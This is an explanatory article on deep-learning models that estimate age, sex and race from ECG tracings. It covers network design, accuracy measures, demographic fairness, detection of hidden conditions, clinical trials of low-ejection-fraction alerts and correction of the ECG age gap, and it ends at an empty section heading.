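# Predicting age, sex and race from the electrocardiogram, and what it means for fair clinical use

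## What an ECG records and how a neural network reads it

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, usually for ten seconds. Doctors have used it for more than a century to diagnose rhythm disturbances, heart attacks and thickened heart muscle. It is cheap and painless, and almost every hospital has the equipment. In recent years researchers have trained neural networks on large archives of ECGs and found that the recordings contain more information about the patient than a cardiologist can read from them.

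A neural network trained for the purpose can estimate a patient's age, sex and race from ten seconds of ECG voltage alone. Attia, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs*, trained one network for age and another for sex on records from the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. On 275,056 patients held back from training, the age estimate was off by 6.9 years on average and the sex was right 90.4% of the time. A later Mayo study, *Assessing and Mitigating Bias in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), included a network that sorted patients into five racial and ethnic groups. It was less accurate, but still did well above chance for Black and for white patients.

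The practical concern is with networks that diagnose disease from the ECG, since hospitals rarely need a computer to estimate a patient's age. If a ten-second tracing carries information about age, sex and race, a diagnostic network may pick it up too, and may then miss more disease in some groups than in others. Whether this happens has to be measured, and interpreting the measurements requires some knowledge of the signal and the networks.

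### The tracing

A standard ECG uses ten wires to record twelve leads. A lead is a pair of electrodes and the tracing they produce, though a combination of several electrodes can replace one of the pair. StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference, divides the twelve into six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF), which view the heart in a vertical plane, and six chest leads (V1 to V6), which view it in a horizontal plane. The line goes up when the wave of electrical activation travels towards a lead's positive electrode and down when it travels away, so the same heartbeat has a different shape in each lead. The machine can calculate four of the limb leads from the other two, so Morcillo, Munroe and colleagues analysed only the eight independent leads in *Disentanglement of Demographic and Genetic Factors on the ECG Morphology*.

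Each beat starts with a small bump, the P wave, as activation spreads through the two upper chambers (the atria). After a short delay, activation reaches the lower chambers (the ventricles), which do most of the pumping, and produces the tall, narrow spikes of the QRS complex. The ST segment, a nearly level stretch, follows while the ventricles stay activated, and the T wave marks their electrical recovery. Clinicians measure the time between these landmarks, and Cleveland Clinic's *Table 1. ECG Parameters* gives the normal ranges for the PR, QRS and QT measurements below.

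| Measurement | What it reflects | Normal range |
|---|---|---|
| PR interval | Time from the start of atrial activation to the start of ventricular activation | 120–200 ms |
| QRS duration | Time the ventricles take to activate | Under 120 ms |
| QT interval | Ventricular activation and recovery together | Under 420 ms, or potentially under 440 ms in women |
| RR interval | Time from one beat to the next, and so the heart rate | About 600–1,000 ms at rest |

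This list has a different limit for women, so people reading ECGs were routinely accounting for sex differences long before neural networks.

The height of the waves also matters. On standard paper, one millivolt moves the line by 10 mm. A common criterion for a thickened left ventricle is that the depth of the S wave in V1 or V2 plus the height of the R wave in V5 or V6 exceeds 35 mm, or 3.5 millivolts. Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007), in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram*, explain that voltage at the skin also depends on the body's geometry and how well the chest tissues conduct, and that the signal weakens as the electrode moves away from the heart. Two people with identical hearts but different builds would therefore have different tracings, and some of what a network learns about a person from an ECG may come from the chest around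 the heart.

### From voltages to an answer

Much like a cardiologist, older ECG software finds the waves, measures them and applies fixed rules. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management* (Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a program is limited to the features somebody chose for it, and that any error in measuring them carries through to the result. A convolutional neural network, the usual type in this field, learns its own features from the raw voltages.

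The Mayo machines sampled each lead 500 times a second, so a ten-second ECG becomes a grid of 60,000 voltages, with 12 rows, one per lead, and 5,000 columns, one for every two milliseconds. Sampling at this rate loses little because it can capture oscillations of up to 250 cycles a second, and most of an adult ECG's diagnostic information is below 100, according to Kligfield and colleagues.

The network then passes filters along each row. A filter is a short list of numbers, called weights. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the voltages beneath them and adds the results. A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 gives 0 over a flat stretch of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 millivolts, and 0.8 over a steep rise of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. This filter would respond strongly to the upstroke of a QRS complex and hardly at all to the level line between beats. Real filters are usually longer, and a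 network has many of them, each producing a new row of numbers.

In the networks that Attia and colleagues built, each block of filters included a few standard operations. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers to keep training stable. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each short window, which shortens the row. A non-linear function lets the network compute more than a weighted sum of its inputs; one common choice replaces every negative number with zero. Because later blocks work on the shortened output of earlier ones, each of their filters covers a longer stretch of the original signal and can respond to the shape of a whole wave or the spacing between waves.

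So far, the network has processed each lead separately. A further block combines the leads, so that the network can respond to patterns such as a tall wave in one lead with a deep wave in another. This order is a design choice. Siontis and colleagues note that a filter can run along time within one lead, across leads at one instant, or over both at once. The combined features then pass through fully connected layers, where every number feeds into every unit of the next layer, to produce the output.

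The form of the output depends on the task. Attia and colleagues' sex network has two outputs, which a softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to 1, for instance 0.8 for male and 0.2 for female. Their age network has a single output, the predicted age in years. A network that predicts racial category needs one output per category, and a network that predicts several diagnoses needs one per diagnosis.

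The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The sex network used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. If the patient is male and the network gives "male" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.1, it is about 2.3. The age network used squared error, so an error of ten years gives a loss of 100 and an error of two years gives a loss of 4. After each small batch of ECGs (64 for age, 16 for sex), an algorithm calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The age network went through the 399,750 training ECGs 20 times and the sex network 12 times.

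Attia and colleagues used another 99,977 ECGs to choose between versions of the networks, and kept the 275,056 test ECGs out of both training and selection. They used only one ECG per patient. An ECG is distinctive enough to work somewhat like a fingerprint, so if the same person appeared in both the training and test data, a network could score well by recognising that person.

No one told these networks what to measure. This is a strength because they can combine faint features across all the leads, but it also meant that Attia and colleagues could not say which features of an ECG led to a particular estimate. Designs have multiplied since 2019, and many later studies use residual networks, in which some connections skip layers so that deeper networks are easier to train. Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, find no design that is best overall,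 partly because the studies differ too much in patients and target conditions for a fair comparison.

### Foundation models

The networks described so far need a label for every training ECG, but a foundation model needs labels only in the second stage of training. Its developers first pretrain a large network on unlabelled ECGs, using a task whose answers come from the signal itself, such as filling in a hidden stretch of the tracing. They then adapt the network to a particular diagnosis with a smaller set of labelled ECGs. *An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) shows the scale this approach can reach.

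*Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?* (Patel, An and Chen, 2026) gives a typical example of the adaptation. The researchers froze the weights of ECG-FM, a model pretrained on about 1.5 million unlabelled ECGs. The frozen model converts each new ECG into 768 numbers, its internal representation of the tracing, and the researchers trained only a small two-layer network to predict heart failure from those numbers. ECG-FM has 90.9 million weights, but the ordinary network they compared it with, which has about 2.5 million, was slightly more accurate overall.

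A model pretrained without labels can still learn personal attributes. *Biosignal Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a model that processes both ECGs and optical pulse recordings like those from smartwatches. A separate prediction program used the model's internal representation to identify patients' gender and estimate their age, with the estimates accounting for 61% of the variation in age between people. If a hospital builds a diagnostic tool on a pretrained model, the tool may therefore inherit information about age and sex that the model was not explicitly trained to predict.

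### Measuring accuracy

Studies of AI-ECG models report several measures of accuracy, and a model can appear equally accurate for two groups of patients by one measure but not by another. In an invented example, a network scores five patients for a weak heart. The three with the condition score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the two without it score 0.5 and 0.2.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Here, the patient with the condition scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the Mayo study of race, the AUC was 0.84 for Black patients, which means that when a Black patient is paired with a patient from the other groups, the network gives the Black patient the higher score for "Black" about 84% of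 the time. The AUC for white patients was 0.76.

To act on a ranking, a clinic needs a threshold, the score above which a result counts as positive. With a threshold of 0.5, the network in the example catches the patients at 0.9 and 0.6 and misses the one at 0.4. Its false-negative rate, the share of people with the condition whom it misses, is one in three. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches all three but also wrongly flags the healthy patient at 0.5. For predicting sex, Attia and colleagues had unequal numbers of men and women in their data and chose a threshold of 0.517 instead of 0.5. When they used the age network to pick out patients aged 40 or over, it found 87.8% of them, a false-negative rate of 12.2%.

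Suppose five patients from another group receive scores that are all 0.15 lower: 0.75, 0.45 and 0.25 for those with the condition, and 0.35 and 0.05 for those without. The ranking has not changed, so the AUC is still 0.83. But at the threshold of 0.5, the network now misses two of the three people who have a weak heart. A study that reports only each group's AUC would show no difference between the groups.

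Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20% each, about 20 should have the condition. If only 10 do, the model overstates the risk twofold, though it may still rank the patients well from highest to lowest risk. Shaulian and colleagues list calibration among the weak points of the evidence for many AI-ECG applications.

For age, studies use the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the error regardless of direction. If a network estimates 50, 62 and 75 for people who are 55, 60 and 68, it is off by 5, 2 and 7 years, and the mean absolute error is 4.7 years. For future events, such as heart failure, studies use the C-index, which extends the AUC to account for when events happen. If one patient develops heart failure after one year and another after five, the model ranks the pair correctly when it gives the first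 patient the higher risk. A C-index of 0.8 means the model correctly ranks 80% of the pairs that can be compared.

### Race, ethnicity and genetic ancestry

Age is a number and hospital records usually list sex as one of two entries, but race is a less settled label. Race and ethnicity are social categories, the first based on appearance and presumed descent and the second on shared culture, language or national origin. Countries define these categories differently, so a person considered Black in the United States may be considered Brown in Brazil. In most ECG studies, patients report their own category. Genetic ancestry is an estimate, based on a person's DNA, of how much of their genome comes from particular ancestral populations, such as 80% West African and 20% European. Two people who report the same category can differ widely in ancestry.

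Racial and ethnic categories vary correspondingly across studies. The Mayo study treats Hispanic or Latino patients as a separate group alongside white, Black, Asian and American Indian patients. The labels in CheXpert, a widely used collection of chest X-rays, fold Hispanic ethnicity into the racial groups (*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, 2026). *Electrocardiographic Findings in Brazilian Adults without Heart Disease* compares White, Brown and Black participants by "race/skin color". *The Impact of Ethnicity on Athlete ECG Interpretation* reviewed 51 papers on athletes' ECGs. The 32 that discussed Black athletes either left "Black" undefined or tied it to African descent. *Beyond Racial Categorization in Sports Cardiology* objects that such a category alone leaves out athletes' geographic origin, sport and sex, which all contribute to ECG differences.

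A network that "predicts race" predicts the race recorded on a form. It can use anything associated with that entry in the training data, including body build, illness and medical treatment, so its success does not show that hearts themselves differ by race. A network trained on American labels would also be predicting something different from one trained on Brazilian labels.

### Encoding, use and unequal error

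A medical model may encode an attribute such as race, use that attribute to make a diagnosis, or make more errors for some groups than for others. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence, though discussions of fairness often treat them as one.

A signal or a model encodes an attribute if someone can recover the attribute from it. The usual test for a model is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's frozen internal representation. If the probe succeeds, the model encodes the attribute, but the model may also encode it when the probe fails, because a linear probe finds only information that a weighted sum can extract. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* reports that more flexible probes could still recover some of the demographic signal from chest X-ray models after all such linear information had been removed.

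Showing that a diagnostic model uses an attribute is harder than showing that it encodes one. A model uses an attribute if its diagnoses depend on the encoded information, but that dependence may be harmless. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) gives the example of detecting glaucoma from eye photographs, where removing information about age from a model often makes it less accurate. The model may have relied on a shortcut, treating older-looking eyes as diseased because glaucoma is more common in old age, in which case it would wrongly flag healthy older people. Alternatively, glaucoma and ageing may change the same part of the eye, so removing the signs of age also removes signs of disease. Something similar is plausible for the ECG, since Attia and colleagues found a weak heart more often among patients whose ECG looked more than seven years older than they were. Matching patients by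 age and sex is one way to tell the two explanations apart.

Unequal error is measured by counting a model's mistakes in each group, and it can arise even if the model doesn't use age, sex or race. Other illnesses that obscure the signs of a disease may be more common in one group, or the diagnoses in the training data may be less reliable for it. A model could also use one of these attributes without producing unequal error. In the Mayo study, a network for detecting a weak heart had an AUC between 0.93 and 0.96 in all five racial and ethnic groups, although a separate network could tell some of those groups apart from the ECG. Racial information in the signal therefore need not make a model worse at ranking patients in one group than in another. The study doesn't show whether the diagnostic network used that information, because the race predictions came from a different network. Groups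 with similar AUCs can also have very different false-negative rates.

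## Heart and health conditions that networks detect and clinicians cannot see

Until recently, doctors could not reliably tell from an ECG how strongly the heart pumps. Since 2019, researchers have trained networks to do this and to detect many other conditions that a cardiologist would not look for in the tracing. Their errors might differ by age, sex or race. The networks may rely partly on patterns that no person can see and partly on ordinary measurements that people could take but do not combine.

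### Demonstrations from 2019 to 2024

The best-studied of these conditions is a low ejection fraction. The ejection fraction is the share of blood in the left ventricle that is pumped out with each beat, and doctors usually measure it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. It can fall long before a patient notices symptoms. A Mayo Clinic team trained a network to detect an ejection fraction of 35% or less, using data from 44,959 patients with both an ECG and an echocardiogram. In 2019 the team reported an AUC of 0.93 in another 52,870 patients. Shaulian and colleagues put the network's sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom it correctly identified) at 86.3% and its specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it correctly identified) at 85.7%.

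Some of the network's false positives may have been early signs of disease. Siontis and colleagues report that patients whom the network flagged, although their scan did not show a low ejection fraction, were about four times as likely to develop one over the next 3.4 years as patients it had cleared. In *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, researchers in Leipzig ran an existing network on 42,291 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms and found a similar fourfold risk. The network's AUC in that study was 0.88, but it was lower in patients with a fast heart rate, atrial fibrillation or wide QRS complexes. The network may be detecting damage before the ejection fraction falls, or other heart disease that later weakens the ventricle.

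Atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers quiver instead of contracting, is easy to see on an ECG during an episode. But it often comes and goes, and it can cause a stroke before anyone records it. Another Mayo network analyzed ECGs taken during normal rhythm for signs of the arrhythmia. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, a narrative review, reports that the network reached an AUC of 0.87 on 36,280 test patients, with a sensitivity of 79.0% and a specificity of 79.5%. Of those patients, 8.4% had the arrhythmia on record. At these rates the network would flag about 9,200 people, of whom about 2,400, or one in four, would be known cases.

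The Mayo researchers then tested the network on about 1,000 patients at risk of stroke, who wore a heart monitor for up to 30 days. The monitors detected atrial fibrillation in 48 of the 633 patients the network had rated high-risk (7.6%) and in 6 of the 370 it had rated low-risk (1.6%), according to *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine*. Later networks have reached AUCs of up to 0.90, but most studies still rely on past records from a single health system, as reported in *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction and Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Sinus-Rhythm Electrocardiograms*, a 2026 review.

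Networks can also predict death. In *Prediction of Mortality From 12-lead Electrocardiogram Voltage Data*, Raghunath, Ulloa Cerna and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 1,169,662 ECGs from 253,397 patients to predict who would die within a year. On 168,914 other patients, 14,207 of whom died, its AUC was 0.88. Among the 45,285 patients whose ECG a physician had read as normal, the AUC was still 0.85. Age probably accounts for part of this accuracy, because older patients are more likely to die and a network can estimate age from the tracing. In *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram for mortality and cardiovascular risk estimation*, Sau, Pastika and colleagues (2024) predicted a survival curve covering up to ten years. Their model had a C-index of 0.775 for death from any cause and 0.832 for death from cardiovascular disease.

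Networks can also detect conditions that originate outside the heart. A network trained on more than 1.5 million ECGs detected high blood potassium from only two leads, with AUCs of 0.853 to 0.883 at different sites. Potassium directly affects the heart's electrical activity, so its effect on the ECG is unsurprising. Anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells or of the haemoglobin they carry, has a less direct link to the ECG. Shaulian and colleagues include it among the conditions that networks have detected, but they consider the evidence much more mature for a low ejection fraction than for most other targets.

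### One network for 1,243 diagnoses

Most of these studies began with a disease already suspected of affecting the ECG. *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram* (Hughes, Theurer and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a single network, PheWASNet, to detect 1,243 diagnoses at once. Each diagnosis has its own small final layer and shares the rest of the network. The labels came from diagnosis codes that doctors entered within 30 days of the ECG. To see which results would repeat, the researchers trained one version on Stanford's records (954,817 ECGs from 318,316 patients) and another on those of Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles medical centre (1,346,791 ECGs from 542,858 patients).

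PheWASNet did better than chance on 1,110 of the 1,243 diagnoses. This is easy to do with so many ECGs, because age, sex and race all affect the tracing, and a network that detects them can beat chance on any disease that is more common in one group. The researchers therefore also required at least 500 ECGs with the diagnosis at each centre, and an AUC above 0.80 at Stanford and above 0.75 at Cedars-Sinai. Seventy-eight diagnoses met these criteria, and 29 of them were cardiovascular. The table lists some of the other 49.

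| Diagnosis | AUC, Stanford | AUC, Cedars-Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| Acute lymphoid leukaemia | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Septicaemia (infection of the blood) | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| End-stage kidney disease | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Neutropenia (too few of one type of white blood cell) | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Aplastic anaemia (failure of the bone marrow to make blood cells) | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Alcoholic liver damage | 0.82 | 0.88 |

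The network had learned signs shared by many diseases rather than a separate sign for each. The researchers set aside the heart conditions and merged overlapping diagnoses, which left 37 conditions. The outputs for four of these (respiratory failure, neutropenia, chronic liver disease and kidney failure) could detect 35 of the 37 almost as well as each condition's own output. For example, the output for respiratory failure detected sepsis with an AUC of 0.84, the same as the output for sepsis. A doctor who received a sepsis alert from such a network would know that the patient was probably very ill, but not necessarily with sepsis.

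A network can achieve a good AUC for a disease largely from demographic information encoded in the ECG. PheWASNet had an AUC of 0.84 for disorders of menstruation at Stanford, but age alone predicted the diagnosis with an AUC of 0.82, and a simple model that used age, sex, race, ethnicity and body mass index reached 0.92. PheWASNet could have achieved its result by recognising the ECGs of younger women. The simple demographic model also outperformed the network on about a tenth of all the diagnoses, including several cancers and diseases of old age.

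Diagnosis codes are also unreliable labels, which probably makes some of the AUCs too low. PheWASNet detected heart failure with a low ejection fraction at an AUC of 0.87 using labels from diagnosis codes. An earlier Stanford network reached 0.94 using labels from echocardiograms.

### How well cardiologists do on the same task

Papers in this field often describe such signals as invisible to the human eye, but relatively few test this. *Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data* (2019), the preprint of the mortality study, includes one such test. Three cardiologists looked at 401 pairs of ECGs and tried to tell which patient in each pair had died within a year. They chose correctly in 55% to 68% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. After a period of study, their scores ranged from 50% to 75%. The researchers drew the pairs only from cases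 that the network got right, so the test could not reveal any ECGs on which a cardiologist would have done better. The results show that the cardiologists could see little of what the network was using, though the best of them could see some of it.

A 2025 test compared cardiologists more directly with EchoNext, a Columbia University network that detects structural heart disease, meaning faults in the heart's valves, walls or chambers. Its developers trained it on more than a million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from eight hospitals, and its AUC on patients from those hospitals was 0.852, according to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*. EchoNext classified 77% of the test cases correctly and the cardiologists 64%, according to The Loh Down on Science's *AI’s on Pulse Patrol*. Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects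 Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* reports that when the cardiologists could also see EchoNext's score, they reached 69%, still below the network alone.

The claim that cardiologists cannot tell a patient's sex from an electrocardiogram rests on opinion. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* calls the task "nearly impossible" for a cardiologist and reports 89% accuracy for a network, but it did not test any cardiologists. Its own results make "nearly impossible" doubtful, because the duration of the QRS complex, which any cardiologist can measure, was enough to classify 69% of people correctly, and a few more measurements raised this to 73%. There appears to be no published test of whether cardiologists can identify sex, or atrial fibrillation hidden in a normal rhythm. The comparisons on predicting death and detecting structural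 disease do not show how well cardiologists would judge age or race.

### How much ordinary measurements can explain

A network may outperform a cardiologist because it uses a feature nobody knew about, or because it weighs familiar features more consistently than a person can. Hughes, Somani and colleagues (2024) compared these two explanations at Stanford in *Simple Models Versus Deep Learning in Detecting Low Ejection Fraction*. They used 40,994 ECGs from patients who also had an echocardiogram within two weeks, and tested every model on the same 11,518 patients, about 10% of whom had an ejection fraction below 35%.

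One model was a neural network that received the raw voltages. Another was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the QRS complex lasts longer than a given time. The random forest received only the 555 measurements that the ECG machine's software makes automatically, such as the heart rate and the area under the QRS complex in a particular lead. The neural network had an AUC of 0.94 and the random forest had an AUC of 0.92, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.08). NT-proBNP, a blood test for heart failure, had an AUC of 0.77 in the patients who had the test.

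The researchers then cut the list to five measurements a doctor can take by hand. A formula based on a weighted sum of the five still had an AUC of 0.86. The table applies the published weights to two invented patients. QTc is the QT interval corrected for heart rate, and a microvolt (µV) is a thousandth of a millivolt.

| Measurement | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the T wave in aVR | 0.00369 per µV | −250 µV | −50 µV |
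| QRS duration in V3 | 0.0203 per ms | 90 ms | 115 ms |
| Heart rate | 0.0197 per beat per minute | 70 | 90 |
| Lowest point of the QRS complex in V3 | −0.000476 per µV | −1,000 µV | −1,500 µV |
| QTc | 0.00673 per ms | 410 ms | 440 ms |
| Total, after subtracting 9.10 | | −3.58 | −1.50 |
| Probability of a low ejection fraction | | 3% | 18% |

The last row converts the total, *t*, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Patient B's heart rate and QRS duration are within normal limits, and a doctor checking each value in turn might not be concerned. Together, however, the five differences make a low ejection fraction nearly seven times as likely. The most heavily weighted measurement is the T wave in aVR, a lead that clinicians often ignore. Much of the network's advantage over human readers in detecting a low ejection fraction may therefore come from combining measurable features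 that readers do not combine by eye.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that simple models transfer better to new hospitals, but their results only partly support this. In the UK Biobank, a study of mostly healthy British volunteers, the neural network's AUC fell to between 0.72 and 0.74, while the five-measurement formula scored 0.83. Only 96 of the 34,280 volunteers had a low ejection fraction, so both estimates are imprecise. At Columbia, with 4,656 cases, the neural network scored 0.88 and the formula 0.80. They could not test the 555-measurement forest at either site because the measurements were not available.

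Simple models also do relatively well at detecting a low ejection fraction. Across the diagnoses in the PheWASNet study, a random forest using the same kind of measurements had an average AUC 0.067 lower than the neural network's. *Development and validation of machine learning algorithms based on electrocardiograms* reports an average advantage of 5.2% for deep learning, although the two methods did equally well on atrioventricular block, a conduction fault that doctors diagnose largely from the PR interval. The raw signal therefore contains useful information that standard measurements miss, but how much varies with the disease.

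### Trials of an alert for low ejection fraction

EAGLE was the first large trial to examine whether detection changes care. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams at 45 clinics and hospitals either to receive a network's results or to continue as usual. The trial covered 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure who had an ECG as part of routine care. Clinicians decided whether to order an echocardiogram, but they received an email suggesting one if the network flagged a patient, and reminders if they neither ordered one nor explained why not, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*.

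Within 90 days, clinicians diagnosed a low ejection fraction (defined as 50% or less) in 2.1% of patients in the alert group and 1.6% in the usual-care group, or one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. Among the 6% of patients whom the network flagged, the figures were 19.5% and 14.5%. Clinicians in the alert group ordered echocardiograms for slightly more patients overall (19.2% against 18.2%), though this difference could be due to chance. The increase was clearer among flagged patients (49.6% against 38.1%). Half of the flagged patients in the alert group still had no echocardiogram, so it is unclear from the trial how many cases the alerts would have uncovered if clinicians had followed them all.

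A second trial, in 13,631 hospital inpatients in Taiwan, had a similar result. New diagnoses rose from 1.1% to 1.5% with no increase in echocardiograms (*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*). Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined these two trials with one of 1,195 pregnant and recently pregnant women in Nigeria. Screening increased new diagnoses by 36%, or one more for every 204 people screened. The Nigerian trial is hard to compare with the others because it also used a digital stethoscope and gave every woman in the screening group an echocardiogram at the start. Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as high in their text but low in their table, which gives good reasons for the lower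 rating, including that clinicians knew which group they were in.

The trials have not shown that more diagnoses help patients, although a benefit would be expected because a low ejection fraction is treatable. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a 2026 review, finds no reduction in deaths or in hospital admissions for heart failure, and no increase in how many patients start the recommended drugs. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to detect such benefits. Two further trials of screening for a low ejection fraction had not reported results by September 2026.

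## Predicting age, and what the error says about health

Hospitals already know their patients' ages, so a network that estimates age from an ECG is mainly interesting for its errors. If a 50-year-old's ECG resembles those of most 60-year-olds, the heart may have aged faster than usual. The ECG age gap is the predicted age minus the real age, which is +10 years in this example. Several research groups have proposed it as a measure of heart health that patients would easily understand. A large gap predicts a higher risk of death, but the raw gap also depends on the person's age and on the population whose ECGs were used to train the network.

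### The Mayo Clinic study

Attia and colleagues used the earliest stored ECG from each of 774,783 adult patients, recorded between 1994 and 2017. The network's age estimates were off by an average of 6.9 years. Guessing the mean age of 58.6 for every patient would have been off by about 13 years, given the standard deviation of 16.2 years. R-squared, the share of the variation in age that the estimates accounted for, was 0.7. It was lower, at 0.62, for the 10% of patients whose sex a separate network got wrong.

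To find out what the errors meant, the researchers randomly chose 100 patients with ECGs spanning at least 20 years and read their medical records. In 51 of them, the average error was under seven years. In four, the predicted age rose almost exactly in step with the real one, and all four were healthy people who had ECGs for check-ups or minor surgery. In another 17, the two ages were only loosely related. These patients had suffered heart attacks, shock or other serious illness, and their predicted age moved away from their real age in the year they fell ill. In most of them, it returned close to their real age once they had recovered.

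One man had several heart attacks before the age of 54, and his ECG age was well above his real age. At 54 he received a heart from a donor who had died at 16, and his ECG age fell to 50. At about 60 he lost weight and stopped taking drugs for blood pressure and diabetes, and his ECG age dropped below his real age. His ECG age never came close to the donor's age, so the network was probably responding to more than the age of the heart muscle.

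Ageing does not reverse within a year, so these recoveries suggest that the gap partly measures how ill someone is at the time. The sample was also small, and it was unusual because people who have ECGs for decades often have a medical reason for them. Attia and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only patients and did not know whether ethnicity affected the results.

### What changes in the tracing with age

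With age, the left ventricle thickens as it pumps against stiffer arteries, and connective tissue gradually replaces some of the heart muscle. *Explainable AI associates ECG aging effects with increased cardiovascular risk* (Hempel, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the two main age-related changes that affect the ECG. The P wave, PR interval, QRS complex and QT interval all tend to lengthen. The average direction of the QRS complex also shifts to the left, according to *Heart age estimated using explainable advanced electrocardiography* (Lindow, Palencia-Lamela and colleagues, 2022).

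The P wave seems to be especially informative. In *Explainable age prediction using a transformer trained on diverse global electrocardiograms*, Berger, Preuer and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a slight change at each point of the tracing would alter the predicted age. The P wave and the short segment after it had the largest effect, particularly in lead V1. Hempel and colleagues, using a different network and method, also found that the P wave in V1 raised the predicted age. In V4, the peak of the QRS complex and the T wave mattered more. Such maps of each region's influence are only a rough guide because, as Berger and colleagues point out, they can highlight the same regions even after a network's weights are replaced with random numbers.

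Standard measurements capture only part of the age signal. Libiseller-Egger, Phelan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-derived cardiovascular age shares a genetic basis with other cardiac phenotypes*, applied the Mayo network to 36,349 volunteers in the UK Biobank. The network's estimates correlated with real age at 0.53, compared with 0.28 for a formula based on the ECG machine's automatic measurements. Simple measurements came much closer to a network's performance in detecting a low ejection fraction.

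### Replications in other countries

Other teams have repeated the experiment using two large public datasets. Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, used PTB-XL, a German collection of 21,837 ECGs from 18,885 patients. Their best single network had an average error of 7.2 years, close to the Mayo result, though it used a small fraction of the data. The error was 6.9 years for people whose ECGs were normal and 7.4 years for the rest.

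The other dataset, CODE, comes from a telehealth service in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. A network trained on it had an average error of 8.4 years. Hempel and colleagues tested this network, without retraining it, in a German population study and found an error of 8.2 years. Its R-squared was about 0.7 in both countries.

Average errors can be misleading when the people tested are close in age. In the UK Biobank, the Mayo network's average error was 6.1 years, lower than the original 6.9. But the volunteers' ages had a standard deviation of only 7.6 years, so guessing the mean age of 64 for everyone would have done about as well.

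### Why the gap must be corrected for age

An age network tends to overestimate the age of young people and underestimate the age of old people, even if all of them are equally healthy. This happens because it is trained to minimize squared error. Suppose an ECG pattern is equally common in 30-year-olds and 50-year-olds. If the network predicts 30, its squared error is 0 for the first group and 400 for the second, an average of 200. If it predicts 40, the squared error is 100 for both. The network therefore learns to predict 40, which makes the younger group look ten years too old and the older group ten years too young.

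In general, the best answer for any ECG is the average age of the patients who have ECGs like it. If the estimates are such averages and rise in a straight line with age, then:

typical estimate = mean age + R² × (real age − mean age)

The slope is the covariance of estimated and real age divided by the variance of real age. When estimates are averages of this kind, that covariance equals the variance of the estimates, so the slope equals R-squared. With the Mayo figures, the estimate for a typical 30-year-old is 58.6 + 0.7 × (30 − 58.6), or 38.6. The last column of the table shows how many people of each age would have a gap above seven years, the cut-off that Attia and colleagues used.

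| Real age | Typical estimate | Typical gap | Share with a gap above +7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38.6 | +8.6 | 58% |
| 58.6 | 58.6 | 0 | 17% |
| 85 | 77.1 | −7.9 | 2% |

These shares assume that estimates for people of the same age follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.4 years, the spread implied by the Mayo figures. A clinic that treated a gap above seven years as a warning would flag most of its 30-year-olds and almost none of its 85-year-olds.

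The gap also falls with age in real data. In the UK Biobank, it fell by 0.37 years for each year of age, so 70-year-olds had gaps about 7.4 years lower than 50-year-olds on average. Berger and colleagues found a fall of 0.25 years per year of age with their network.

The usual correction fits a line to the gap against age and subtracts the gap expected at each person's age. With the Mayo figures, a 30-year-old whose estimate is 45 has a raw gap of +15 years but a corrected gap of +6.4. An 85-year-old whose estimate is 85 has a raw gap of zero but a corrected gap of +7.9, so that person's ECG looks older than those of most people the same age.

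### The gap and the risk of death

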